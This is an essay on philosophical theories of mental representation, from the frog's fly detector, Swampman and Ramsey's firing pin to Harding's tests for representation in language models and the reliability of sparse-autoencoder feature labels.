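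The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and several colleagues defend a more radical position than Churchland's, the interface theory of perception. *Objects of consciousness* compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets someone open a file, but nothing inside the computer is blue or rectangular. Similarly, when someone sees a lion, something in the world triggers the perception, but it almost surely doesn't resemble a lion. *Interfacing consciousness* gives the main argument. How much an action benefits an organism depends on the organism and its options as well as on the world, so these benefits generally don't preserve the world's structure. If natural selection tunes perception to these benefits, perception won't preserve that structure either.

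Suppose a frog can choose among four pools, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres deep, and gets 10 points from either of the middle two and nothing from the others. An eye with only two states could use one for the two shallowest pools and the other for the two deepest. This preserves the order of the depths, but each group averages 5 points, so the eye doesn't help the frog choose. An eye that used one state for the two middle depths and the other for both extremes would let the frog get 10 points every time. Selection would favour the second eye, even though it responds identically to the shallowest pool and the deepest.

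The second eye has not made a mistake, however. If its first state means "between 2 and 3 metres", that state is true whenever it occurs. The eye's states omit the order of the depths, but they don't misrepresent it. The argument shows that payoffs affect which distinctions an organism makes, but to show that the organism's perceptions are false, we would also need to know what they represent. The eager detector is a better example for the interface theory because it fires at 70 things that aren't insects, but those firings are false only if firing means "insect".

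*Interfacing consciousness* says the probability that an apple exists independently of how anyone observes it is "almost certainly zero". This conclusion also requires a reason to think that actual payoffs are typical of possible payoffs. Actual payoffs depend on facts such as how fast a tiger can run. *Objects of consciousness* includes a similar objection from a critic, who says that if a hungry tiger is charging, truth "works in the service of fitness". The critic also asks why, if truth is of so little use, we have perceptual systems rather than just kaleidoscopes for eyes.

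### Whose goals count?

The purposes in these examples came from outside the frog, and the goals in Smolensky's hypothesis might also come from outside the system. Smolensky admitted that the number of goals a system has depends partly on how many we choose to attribute to it. A river meets the goal of carrying messages from A to B if A and B are in suitable places, and a homing pigeon can do it between many more places. For Smolensky, a cognitive system differs from a river or a thermostat in how many goals it meets and in how many conditions.

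De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, called this a "misdiagnosis". A thermostat's purpose belongs entirely to the people who designed it or use it, so it is not a cognitive system, and making it more complicated would not change that. When Smolensky speaks of a goal, de Sousa asks whose goal it is.

The paper's title refers to the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained how vision could find the edges of objects by applying calculus to changes in brightness across an image. Calculus also describes how a stone falls, but nobody thinks that the stone represents calculus. A cook following a memorised recipe, however, clearly does represent the recipe. De Sousa distinguished the eye from the stone by the reason the eye works as it does. Like the defenders of teleosemantics, he defined a process's goal by its history. Cells that detect edges are there because detecting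 edges helped earlier animals, while the stone's fall has no such explanation. De Sousa also required that this history be evolutionary for a representation to belong to the system itself.

To connect such goals with content, de Sousa used a proposal by the philosopher Mohan Matthen. Selection favours animals in which the content of a detector state matches the content of the effector state it leads to. When a frog's eye registers prey on the left, for example, the frog eats only if its tongue shoots left. Matthen wanted to explain why our beliefs follow one another logically, and de Sousa extended the idea to Smolensky's subsymbolic states.

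De Sousa is right that complexity doesn't give goals an owner, and Smolensky's own example of the river carrying messages supports the criticism. But it's less clear why only evolution can give them one. In a footnote, de Sousa distinguished levels of supervision in machine learning. NETtalk's trainers told it the correct output every time. Other machines learn only whether they succeeded. With the least supervision, a machine discovers its own categories, guided only by some very general "values". The designers of an automaton called Darwin III claimed that it did this. De Sousa wrote that such categories would be the device's own and not imposed from outside. Darwin III did not evolve, so this is hard to reconcile with the claim that only evolution gives goals an owner. Either the goals of such a machine still belong to the people who chose its values, or learning can give a system goals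 of its own.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman would walk and talk like anyone else, but on theories that base content on evolutionary history, its states would have no content, so it couldn't be right or wrong about anything. Smolensky's hypothesis doesn't refer to history, so it would apply to Swampman as it does to us, provided that Swampman had goals.

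Millikan accepts that Swampman lacks content. As Shea reports her argument, humans are a historical kind, united by descent, so what is true of humans would be true of Swampman only by accident. Shea objects that Swampman would fall off a cliff exactly as a human does, and not by accident. Millikan must then explain why generalisations about content depend on descent when generalisations about falling do not. Papineau responds to the Swampman case differently. He argues that swamp creatures don't exist, and that our actual practice of explaining behaviour depends on properties with a history, even if a world full of swamp creatures would call for a different practice.

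Shea's own argument is about what counts as success. Suppose that lightning creates two machines. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that the objects bounce off the edge of its hand. Then a random change inside Catcher makes it behave exactly like Misser. Nothing in Catcher's present make-up settles whether it is now misrepresenting where objects are or succeeding at something new. But if Catcher had learned to catch things because catching brought a reward, the change would clearly have made it worse at what it had learned to do.

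This is a good argument that a system's present dispositions can't by themselves determine what counts as success. Shea rejects defining success as whatever would benefit the system in the future, because almost any outcome would be beneficial in some circumstances, and because future benefits can't explain why a system behaves as it does now.

The history can be short, though. Shea recognises three processes that can give a system functions without a designer's intentions: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's survival. Swampman has none of these histories at first, but would begin to acquire functions, and therefore content, soon after it started learning and feeding itself. Shea restricts the conclusion to the unconscious processing his theory covers, and leaves open that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the start.

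### Functions from training

If learning can give a system functions, then learning, as well as evolution, can set a standard for error. In Shea's example, a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The clapping then has the function of making the parent smile, whatever the child's ancestors did. The same reasoning seems to apply to back-propagation, where a weight reaches its trained value because earlier changes to it lowered the network's error. Landau and Keren likewise think that lacking an evolutionary history need not prevent large language models from having representations.

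Training by back-propagation gives hidden states the function of helping the outputs match the trainer's targets. Success at this function is a standard of truth only if the targets are true. Success and truth are more closely linked when feedback depends on a physical result, as when a robot's behaviour changes according to whether it reached a charger.

A trained network may also get functions from its designers. Shea accepts design as a source of functions but not as part of an explanation of where content originally comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content. The functions a network gets from design can differ from those it gets from training. In the story of the camouflaged tanks, the designers wanted a tank detector, and the network clearly failed by that standard on new photographs. It is less clear whether it failed by the standard of its training, because tanks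 and morning light always appeared together in the original photographs.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained network. The two networks would give the same output for every input, but on a historical theory, only the trained one would be making a mistake if both called a cat a dog, absurd as that may seem. As with Catcher and Misser, the reason is that nothing in the untrained network's past makes "dog" the wrong response to a cat. A deliberate copy of the trained network is different, because its weights result from the original's training.

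### How correct representation explains success

Smolensky starts with success and uses it to say when states are veridical. Shea also needs a standard of success before there can be content, but then uses correct representation to explain why a system succeeds on a given occasion. The outcomes to be explained are what he calls task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system can produce from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that selection, learning, survival or design accounts for. An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps to explain, in the right way, how the system performs its task functions. (Structural correspondences can play the same role.)

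Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line to a charger. Suppose the charger is at 10 metres (the numbers here are invented). One register, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, stores the number 10. The machine subtracts r from t, uses the difference to drive its wheels, and stops when the difference is 0. At 3 metres the difference is 7, so it moves forward. If interference makes r 2 too high, r is 10 and the difference is 0 when the machine is only at 8 metres. The machine then stops 2 metres short because r misrepresents its position.

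Shea points out that errors spread in a predictable direction. Since r is wrong, the difference is also wrong, but a mistake in the subtraction would have left r correct. This suggests a way to locate failures, which Smolensky thought impossible in general, but it also depends on the machine's history. Raising t to 12 would also get the machine to its charger, so from the present workings alone we could equally blame t. We blame r because it matched the machine's position on earlier successful trips and has changed since. If r had always read 2 too high and t had always been 12, the machine would have reached the charger every time, and we would have no reason to call either register wrong, because a reading of 10 would represent 8 metres in this machine.

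Shea's approach also explains the eager detector better. If its firing means "insect", every catch follows a correct firing and every wasted snap follows a false one. Correct representation therefore explains each successful snap, even though a detector that makes many false alarms does better over the whole day than the strict one. Smolensky's hypothesis doesn't separate the success of a single act from the success of a policy. Shea allows that learning or selection may favour a system that often misrepresents, that an act based on a correct state can fail through clumsiness, and that one based on a false state can succeed by luck. Because success and veridicality are different things on this view, veridicality can help to explain success.

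In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary on the book of the same title, Rupert (2021) objects that cognitive science aims to explain why people's behaviour departs from chance, rather than success and failure as such. For example, people who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture, and it makes little sense to call this a success or a failure. Rupert considers the reply that behaviour succeeds when it serves the person's own goals, but points out that explicit goals already have content. He also doubts that purely biological goals could account for doodles on a notebook, or for a person who refuses food because of an eating disorder.

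Shea replied that in cases such as priming, the physical properties of the states explain the behaviour, not their content. He also said that success and failure help us work out what representations are and what fixes their content, and that this can help us understand many other uses of representation. This is a reasonable answer to the "lamp" example, but Rupert's point about goals is harder to answer. Learning might give a person's doodling a function, but someone would have to identify the feedback and show that it had shaped the behaviour.

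Other critics accept that Shea's machine succeeds or fails, but deny that explaining this requires content. Shea argues that content captures patterns that a step-by-step causal account would miss. If the machine could register its position by sight or by counting turns of its wheels, a causal account would describe two different processes, whereas "r represents position" covers both. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, answers that "r correlates with position" covers both just as well. Egan also thinks that when several correlations would explain the same success, Shea picks one because it gives a simpler explanation, and that this reflects theorists' preferences, not a fact about the system. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects that step-by-step accounts are too weak a rival to test Shea's view against. Dynamic systems theory, which describes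 how a whole system changes over time, already offers explanations of goal-directed behaviour that don't mention representations.

Shea thinks that anyone who accepts his combination of functions, correlations and internal processing has accepted everything he means by representation, and can dispute only the label. Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, but they differ little over the charging machine. Both can say that r read 2 too high and that this is why the machine stopped at 8 metres. Shea adds that the reading was *false*. That is a fair description given the machine's history, but it isn't needed to predict that the machine would stop at 8 metres.

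## Whether a detector's signal is a representation at all

Theories of what the frog's signal represents all assume that it represents something. Some philosophers deny this because they think a detector's signal is only a link in a causal chain. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, made the best-known case for this view and concluded that treating detectors as representations is of no use to cognitive science.

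### The firing pin

Ramsey asks anyone who posits a representation to say what it does in the system that makes it one, a demand he calls the job description challenge. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, retells his illustration. Suppose a theorist says that an organism contains a pump, and explains that the pump absorbs a chemical and does nothing else. A thing that only absorbs is a sponge, so calling it a pump is false as well as unhelpful. Ramsey's argument about detectors runs as follows:

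1. Something is a representation only if it does a representation's job, which is to stand in for something else. Driftwood that happens to trace the way to a lake is not a map until someone uses it as one.
2. A detector's job is to respond reliably to some condition and then to cause something else.
3. The firing pin of a gun does this job. It responds to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, and designers put it there to do so.
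4. A firing pin represents nothing.
5. So doing a detector's job is not enough to make a state a representation, even if a designer or natural selection put the state there to do it.
6. So calling a detector's state a representation explains nothing that calling it a relay would not.

Claim 6 needs more support than claim 5 provides. The pin example shows that being a detector isn't enough to make something a representation, but a fibre in the frog's eye might have something that the pin lacks. Most of those who reply to Ramsey try to say what that is. In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi accepts that it is absurd to say a pin represents the trigger, but doubts that cognitive scientists rely on a notion of representation loose enough to imply that it does.

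Ramsey opens his book, in the chapter *Demands on a representational theory*, by comparing mental representations to the solid spheres of early astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the stars circled the Earth every day, and a solid sphere explained why they kept their relative positions. In Copernicus's system, the stars stood still and needed no sphere, but he kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey thinks representations have had a similar history. They helped explain the mind in theories that compared it to a conventional computer program, and researchers kept the word when they moved on to neural networks. If every inner state that responds to an input represents that input, then a theory of the mind without representations is almost inconceivable, and finding that the mind has them is no longer an interesting discovery.

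Ramsey does accept inner models as representations, such as a structure in a rat's brain that matches the layout of a maze and helps the rat find its way. But even a simple detector can match something in this way. The strip in an old-fashioned thermostat is made of two metals that shrink at different rates, so it bends further as the room gets colder, and the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures. However, nothing uses the strip as a substitute for the room, for example to work out in advance what opening a window would do.

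### Salay's extension to all neurons

Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, accepts Ramsey's argument and adds that *no* justification for calling neurons detectors is possible. This further claim relies on a distinction between concepts that depend only on the thing itself, such as hydrogen (an atom with one proton), and concepts that depend on a role in a wider system, such as worker ant. An ant alone in a jar has no role in a colony, so it is not a worker. Salay argues that "detector" is a concept of the second kind. A magnetised rod moves towards metal wherever it is, but it is a metal detector only where someone uses it to find metal. Since descriptions of neurons as neurons leave out the wider system, Salay concludes that the concept of a detector can never apply at that level.

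The ant example suggests a weaker conclusion. An entomologist can point to one ant in a colony and correctly call it a worker. Similarly, a fibre in a living frog could be a detector because of its role in the frog, though the same fibre in a dish would not be. This also applies to a hidden unit, whose activation of 0.75 means nothing apart from its connections. Salay has a good reason not to read a cell's meaning off its responses alone, but that reason does not rule out a justification that mentions the rest of the animal.

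### Recruitment by learning

Dretske's theory does take the rest of the animal into account. In Salay's account of Dretske's 1988 version, a state represents a condition if the two come and go together, the condition helps to cause the state, and the state has the function of carrying information about the condition. A strong electric field is a necessary cause of lightning, but lightning doesn't represent the field because it doesn't have the function of carrying information about it.

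Dretske used an imaginary animal called Buster to explain how a state could acquire this function. Buster can see dangerous things called Os, so some state inside it already indicates when an O is near. As Buster learns to avoid Os, that state comes to control its movements. Dretske held that learning gives the state this control *because of* what it indicates, and that this turns the indicator into a representation.

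Ramsey doubts that a detector is used because it carries information. To say that one thing carries information about another, he argues, means only that somebody could use the first to find out about the second. Salt dissolves when water falls on it, and an observer could infer from this that the salt is wet, but the inference plays no part in the dissolving. Similarly, magnetic bacteria swim down to water with little oxygen, and their magnets affect which way they swim, but Ramsey sees no sense in which their propellers use the magnets to discover anything about the water. He calls the magnets a "causal mediator" rather than an "informer".

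However, Dretske needs to claim only that the magnets would not have come to guide the bacteria if their direction had been unrelated to oxygen, not that information is an extra force. That claim is about why selection favoured one arrangement over another, and it could be true even if nothing in the bacteria infers anything.

Back-propagation provides an unusually exact example. The change in a weight depends on the sending unit's activation multiplied by the error signal at the receiving unit, added up over the training cases. Suppose an output unit for "dog" gives 0.5 for every picture, and the training set has two dogs and two cats. With the usual squashing function, the error signal is −0.125 for each dog and 0.125 for each cat. If a hidden unit has an activation of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for cats, the sum is

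2(0.9)(−0.125) + 2(0.1)(0.125) = −0.2

so learning raises the weight from that unit to the output. For a hidden unit with an activation of 0.5 for every picture, the sum is 0 and the weight stays the same. Learning therefore gives the first unit more control over the output because its activation varies with whether the picture shows a dog. This differs from Buster's case in one respect. Buster's state indicated Os before the learning began, whereas back-propagation also changes what the hidden units respond to as it goes along.

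Engineers connect a thermostat's strip to the furnace because it bends in the cold, and selection presumably preserved the link between the frog's convexity fibres and its tongue because what excited the fibres was often food. But gun designers also put the firing pin where it is because it moves when someone pulls the trigger. So although Dretske can answer the complaint about information as a force, being recruited for what it responds to isn't enough to distinguish a detector from a firing pin.

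### What happens after the signal

Consumer-based theories can draw the distinction by what the next part of the system needs to work. When the pin strikes, the powder burns whether or not anyone pulled the trigger. But the frog's tongue feeds the frog only if there is food in front of it, and the signal can occur when there is none. Tonneau reports another of Ramsey's examples, a tree he planted for its shade. The length of the tree's shadow depends on the position of the sun, but a person sitting under it needs only the shade, so this case also differs from the frog's.

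A thermostat's strip counts as a representation on this test. Turning on the furnace serves its purpose only if the room is cold, and a candle under the strip can keep the furnace off in a cold room. A hidden unit that responds to dogs also passes if training has given the network's output the function of matching correct labels, because an output that depends on the unit then succeeds only if the picture shows a dog.

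A defender of Ramsey could say that a gun's job is to fire only when its owner chooses. A gun that goes off when dropped fails at that job, and on this description the pin seems to indicate the owner's choice after all. The test therefore depends on a principled way to say what a system's job is. The frog's evolutionary history may provide one, and the gun's designers decide what its job is.

Artiga counts many detectors as representations because giving them content helps to explain behaviour, guides research and allows for error. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* argues that scientists rely on a notion of representation that permits error when they infer how normal vision works from patients with brain damage. According to the same review, the book also addresses the difficulty that representations seem to have their effects because of their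 physical or biological properties, not because of what they mean. This is true of the frog's fibres, but also of a paper map, which affects its reader through light reflected from ink. Ramsey accepts maps as representations, so he can't reject detectors on this ground alone.

### Content as the theorist's gloss

Egan, who treats content as a gloss that theorists add to their explanations, agrees with Ramsey that the physical workings do all the causing. But Egan's view still easily allows theorists to describe the thermostat, the frog and the hidden unit as representing things. An engineer can say that the thermostat's strip represents the cold, and this requires nothing of the strip beyond how it bends and what it is connected to. A physiologist can say that a convexity fibre represents small dark moving things, while an ecologist says that it represents food. They don't contradict each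 other if each label suits its own explanation. The label "generation" for a hidden unit in the family-tree network helps to explain the network's success on new facts. A firing pin gets no such label because the mechanics of the gun already explain everything people want to know about it.

But then the frog's signal was mistaken about the pellet only under the ecologist's label, which seems acceptable in the frog's case. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises the separate difficulty that a deflationary theory must still explain what makes a physical system eligible for such labels. Egan would presumably answer that a system is eligible if its states vary with something outside it and this helps it do something that needs explaining. The thermostat meets those conditions, so Egan's view makes it less important whether the thermostat *really* represents, but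 it doesn't give a sharp boundary between systems that qualify and those that don't.

### Present, usable and used

Researchers also mean different things by "representation", and some of their disagreements disappear once they say which. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a form that the system could use, and preferably both. At the third, the system must actually use it. The two-unit frog provides an example of each, since its pattern contains all the information needed to divide the four objects in any way:

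| Division of the four objects | Information present? | Could one receiving unit extract it? | Does the frog use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly and beetle from twig and shadow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fly and twig from beetle and shadow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fly and shadow from beetle and twig | Yes | No | No |

Whether information is useful is separate from whether it is in a usable form. A simple readout might be able to extract the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's internal state, but the texture doesn't help the rat find the cheese. It would be useful if the rat could climb out. Conversely, the signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object is in view, but that information needs much more processing before a simple readout can extract it.

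At the first level, all the activity in a hidden layer represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents excitement. Many computer scientists use the word "represent" this way, and it does no harm if they only want to compare the mathematical properties of layers. But this usage can't explain why anyone would say that a late layer represents dogs and the pixels don't. The pixels carry at least as much information about dogs as any layer computed from them, though later layers can put that information in a more usable form.

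The second level allows for a kind of error. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds the same way to faces and to such outlets, at the first level it represents "face or outlet" and is right both times. If we assume its task is to find other people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. But the researcher supplies that assumption, and Baker and colleagues point out that the second level has no way to settle disagreements about it.

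To reach the third level, a researcher usually has to intervene. For example, neurons in one part of a monkey's brain respond to the direction of moving dots, and altering their activity changes the monkey's judgement of the direction. By this standard, Lettvin and colleagues' recordings showed only that the frog's fibres carried information about small dark objects in a form that later cells could plausibly use. Ewert's work on toads came much closer to showing that the animal uses such information. But as Baker and colleagues note, showing that prey capture depends on a state does not show what the state's content is.

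A thermostat passes at all three levels. Its strip carries information about the temperature, the contact responds directly to the strip's position, and the furnace depends on the contact. So the levels clarify what a researcher has shown, but they do not answer Ramsey, who could reply that "use" here means no more than "effect".

### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns ideas like these into tests for language models. The tests split a network at some layer. The upstream part produces the layer's activation pattern, and the downstream part turns that pattern into an output. Across the inputs of a task, the layer's patterns represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular, if they meet three conditions: they carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform the task, and a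 pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Testing for information requires a probe that predicts the property from patterns it has not trained on. The probe's average loss, a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the truth, puts a lower limit on the information in the layer:

information ≥ H − loss

where H is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the pattern. If singular and plural are equally common, H is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits.

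To test whether a model uses information about a property, the experimenter changes the activation pattern so that probes for that property become less certain while the predictions of probes for other properties barely change. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that reflects what was removed. Suppose a model completing "The man with the children" gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number moves both to 50%, that is good evidence that the model uses it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the change has affected tense rather than number.

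The experimenter tests for misrepresentation by taking cases where the model fails and moving the pattern towards the correct value of the property. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model fails because a layer misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the pattern so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

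All three tests work on the two-unit frog. The sum of its two activations separates prey from non-prey, so the sum carries that information. If we remove the information by setting the sum to 1 for every object while keeping the difference, the fly's pattern changes from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), and the frog never snaps, even at flies and beetles. If we instead remove the difference and keep the sum, the fly's pattern becomes (0.6, 0.6) and the frog snaps as before, so it doesn't use the difference. If dim light makes a twig produce (0.9, 0.3), the frog snaps at it by mistake. Lowering both numbers by 0.2 stops the snap, which suggests that the pattern misrepresented the twig as prey.

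These tests are harder to carry out in a large network. Researchers can't check every probe that might resemble what the downstream part does, so Harding proposes training several and treating them as a sample. They also can't list every other property that the change should leave alone, but comparing its effects with those of random changes of the same size gives some idea of how much else it disturbs. Sometimes two properties are so closely linked that no experiment can change one without the other, and Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which of them the layer represents.

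The experimenter also has to choose the property and the task. When a pellet produces the same pattern as a fly, lowering the sum saves the frog a useless snap, so by this test the pattern misrepresents the pellet as *food*. But if the chosen property is "small, dark, moving thing", the pattern was already correct. The tests can therefore show that the frog relies on the sum, but not which of these two properties the sum represents.

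Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions much like those on information and use but rejects the one on misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation helps to explain failure. Yetman answers that an accurate map of Toronto leads to failure if its owner always holds it the wrong way round, and that a map with only the highways right is good enough for someone who stays on the highways. These examples show that accuracy and success do not always go together, as with the eager detector. But the second map still misrepresents the side streets, so it meets Harding's condition. The condition is also worth keeping because a state that could never be wrong would have no definite content.

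Yetman offers four conditions that are together supposed to suffice for representation: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. They are partly meant to answer Ramsey's complaint that researchers call every causal intermediary a representation. Yet a gun's firing pin seems to satisfy all four. Its position carries information about the trigger, and the gun's response to the trigger depends on it in a wide range of circumstances. If the gun's task is to fire when and only when someone pulls the trigger, the pin also passes Harding's tests, since holding back a pin that has slipped would prevent a mistaken shot. This is less of a problem for Harding, who presents the tests as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete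 definition.

### Do theories of content presuppose it?

Wu raises a different objection to theories of content by asking how a physical system could *first* come to have representations. Wu is interested in states that are about something, that the system uses in a way that depends on what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. Wu examines five traditions, including teleosemantics, and argues that each starts from a system that already has such states.

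Wu grants that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but sees a problem in the requirement that selection favoured a state for guiding behaviour. In Wu's view, a system that uses a state as a guide is already using it as a representation, so we must also explain how that use began, and that explanation will have the same problem. Saying that the use is innate only moves the question back to the animal's ancestors. A purely physical description would end the regress, but Wu thinks it would not explain why the physical states count as representations.

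The regress starts only if "use" already means use *as a representation*, and Dretske's theory doesn't require that. Before Buster learns anything, it needs a state that occurs when an O is near and muscles that the state could come to control, and neither has to be about anything. Likewise, the hidden unit in the dog and cat example needed only an activation that differed between the pictures. Wu could still ask why the result of this process counts as representation. Dretske's answer, which isn't circular even if one finds it unconvincing, is that representation consists in having a function acquired in this way.

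A defender of detectors can therefore avoid Wu's regress by describing use in causal terms, but must then answer Ramsey, who holds that causes and effects alone make the signal only a relay. The best answer is that the frog's tongue, unlike the powder in a gun, needs more than a signal to do its job. This gives "the signal was wrong" a definite meaning without assuming that anything in the frog understands the signal. It also implies that the thermostat's strip is a representation, and anyone who finds that absurd must require more of the frog than having a detector.

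## What experiments on trained networks show

Harding's three conditions concern what a pattern of activation varies with, whether the network uses it, and whether it can misrepresent. Recent experiments provide plenty of evidence about what patterns vary with and, for small networks, some very good evidence about whether the network uses them. Misrepresentation is harder to study, because researchers can't call a pattern wrong without some reason to think it has a particular meaning.

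### More features than units

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model must tell apart more than 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using activation vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. So it can't have a unit for each token. Researchers usually suppose instead that each feature of the input, such as being the name of a city, has its own direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the pattern for several features at once as a sum:

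pattern = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A unit in the next layer can then pick out a feature with a single weighted sum.

Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature". If any function of the input counts as a feature, so does "fly or twig". If only properties that people understand count, a network could never learn a feature that was new to science. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single unit. This definition narrows down the candidates for content, but it doesn't explain why a particular direction has one content rather than another.

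Directions at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a layer of n units has room for only n of them. Elhage and colleagues tested what happens with more features by training a tiny network to pass five features through two units and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five like the corners of a pentagon. Fitting more features than units into a layer is superposition in the newer, narrower sense, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes as a subtype of distributed representation.

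The pentagon arrangement works when one feature is present but can fail when two occur together. If one feature is fully present, a readout along its own direction gives 1, readouts along the two neighbouring directions give 0.31, and readouts along the other two give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to 0 leaves only the right feature. If two features that aren't neighbours occur together, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction between them, so the output shows the middle feature, which is absent, and neither of the two that are present. No readout could tell this case from a weak instance of the middle feature, because both produce exactly the same pattern. Detector semantics allows the pattern to mean "the middle feature, or the other two together", so the output need not count as a mistake.

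Interference can be far weaker in a large layer. Liu and colleagues cite a lower limit on the largest overlap among ν directions in m dimensions:

√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

When five directions share two dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.61 or more, but for 50,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions this minimum falls to 0.015. An analysis of four families of open language models found strong superposition in all of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that in small trained models, the number of represented features rises with the width of the layer until every feature has a direction.

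A model's tokens are easy to count, but nobody has a list of its more abstract features. Researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats this as direct evidence of superposition. The strength of that argument depends on how reliable the extraction method is.

### How features are found and labelled

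The method uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out how it works:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation pattern x at one layer for every token.
2. Turn each x into a much longer list of numbers z, perhaps 32 times as long, using a weighted sum for each entry and a rule that sets most entries to 0.
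3. Give each entry zⱼ a direction dⱼ, and rebuild the original pattern as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt pattern, plus a penalty for having many entries active at once.

After training, each entry of z is a candidate feature, usually called a latent, but it has no label yet. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to label a latent. Software collects the passages that activate it most, and a language model writes a description of what they have in common. A language model then uses that description to predict which tokens in other passages activate the latent. If the predictions are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

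This applies detector semantics routinely and on a large scale. A label based on the inputs that activate a latent most strongly may miss most of the other inputs that activate it, as may the names Lettvin and colleagues gave to the frog's fibres.

### Random networks and random directions

Heap and colleagues applied the procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. As a control, they also gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. So the scores do reflect information in the activations. Even a random network preserves a good deal about which token it is processing, and an autoencoder can find it.

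Latents from random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found only small similarities between the features of a trained Pythia model and those of a randomised copy.

Theories of content interpret these results very differently. If a latent in a random network activates for "river" and little else, the label "river" accurately describes its responses. On detector semantics, the latent therefore means "river", although the network has learned nothing and produces gibberish. On theories that require a function or a use, it means nothing. Anyone who reports a high interpretability score as evidence of what a model *represents* is therefore assuming the detector theory, perhaps without intending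 to.

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activation patterns made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the patterns, so an autoencoder can reconstruct patterns fairly well without recovering most of the directions they were made from.

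They then trained autoencoders on real language models, including Gemma 2 2B, but fixed some of the parts at random values or kept them close to random ones. These partly random autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the pattern | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
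| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the random baselines was partly trained. Each direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. This allowed it to reach a cosine of 0.6 with whatever direction training pushed it towards, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline's good results could therefore mean that it learned something real, but they still show that the tests can't distinguish a direction the model uses from one that is only partly aligned with it.

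Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. This isn't surprising, since any layer allows many readouts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses.

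### Features that need several directions

Some properties need a curve rather than a straight line. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports work showing that language models represent whole numbers on a helix and use it for arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock. In a cycle of ten, for example, each step is a turn of 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, or one full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. A single direction could put the numbers in order, but it would put 9 as far as possible from 0, and the sum wouldn't wrap around.

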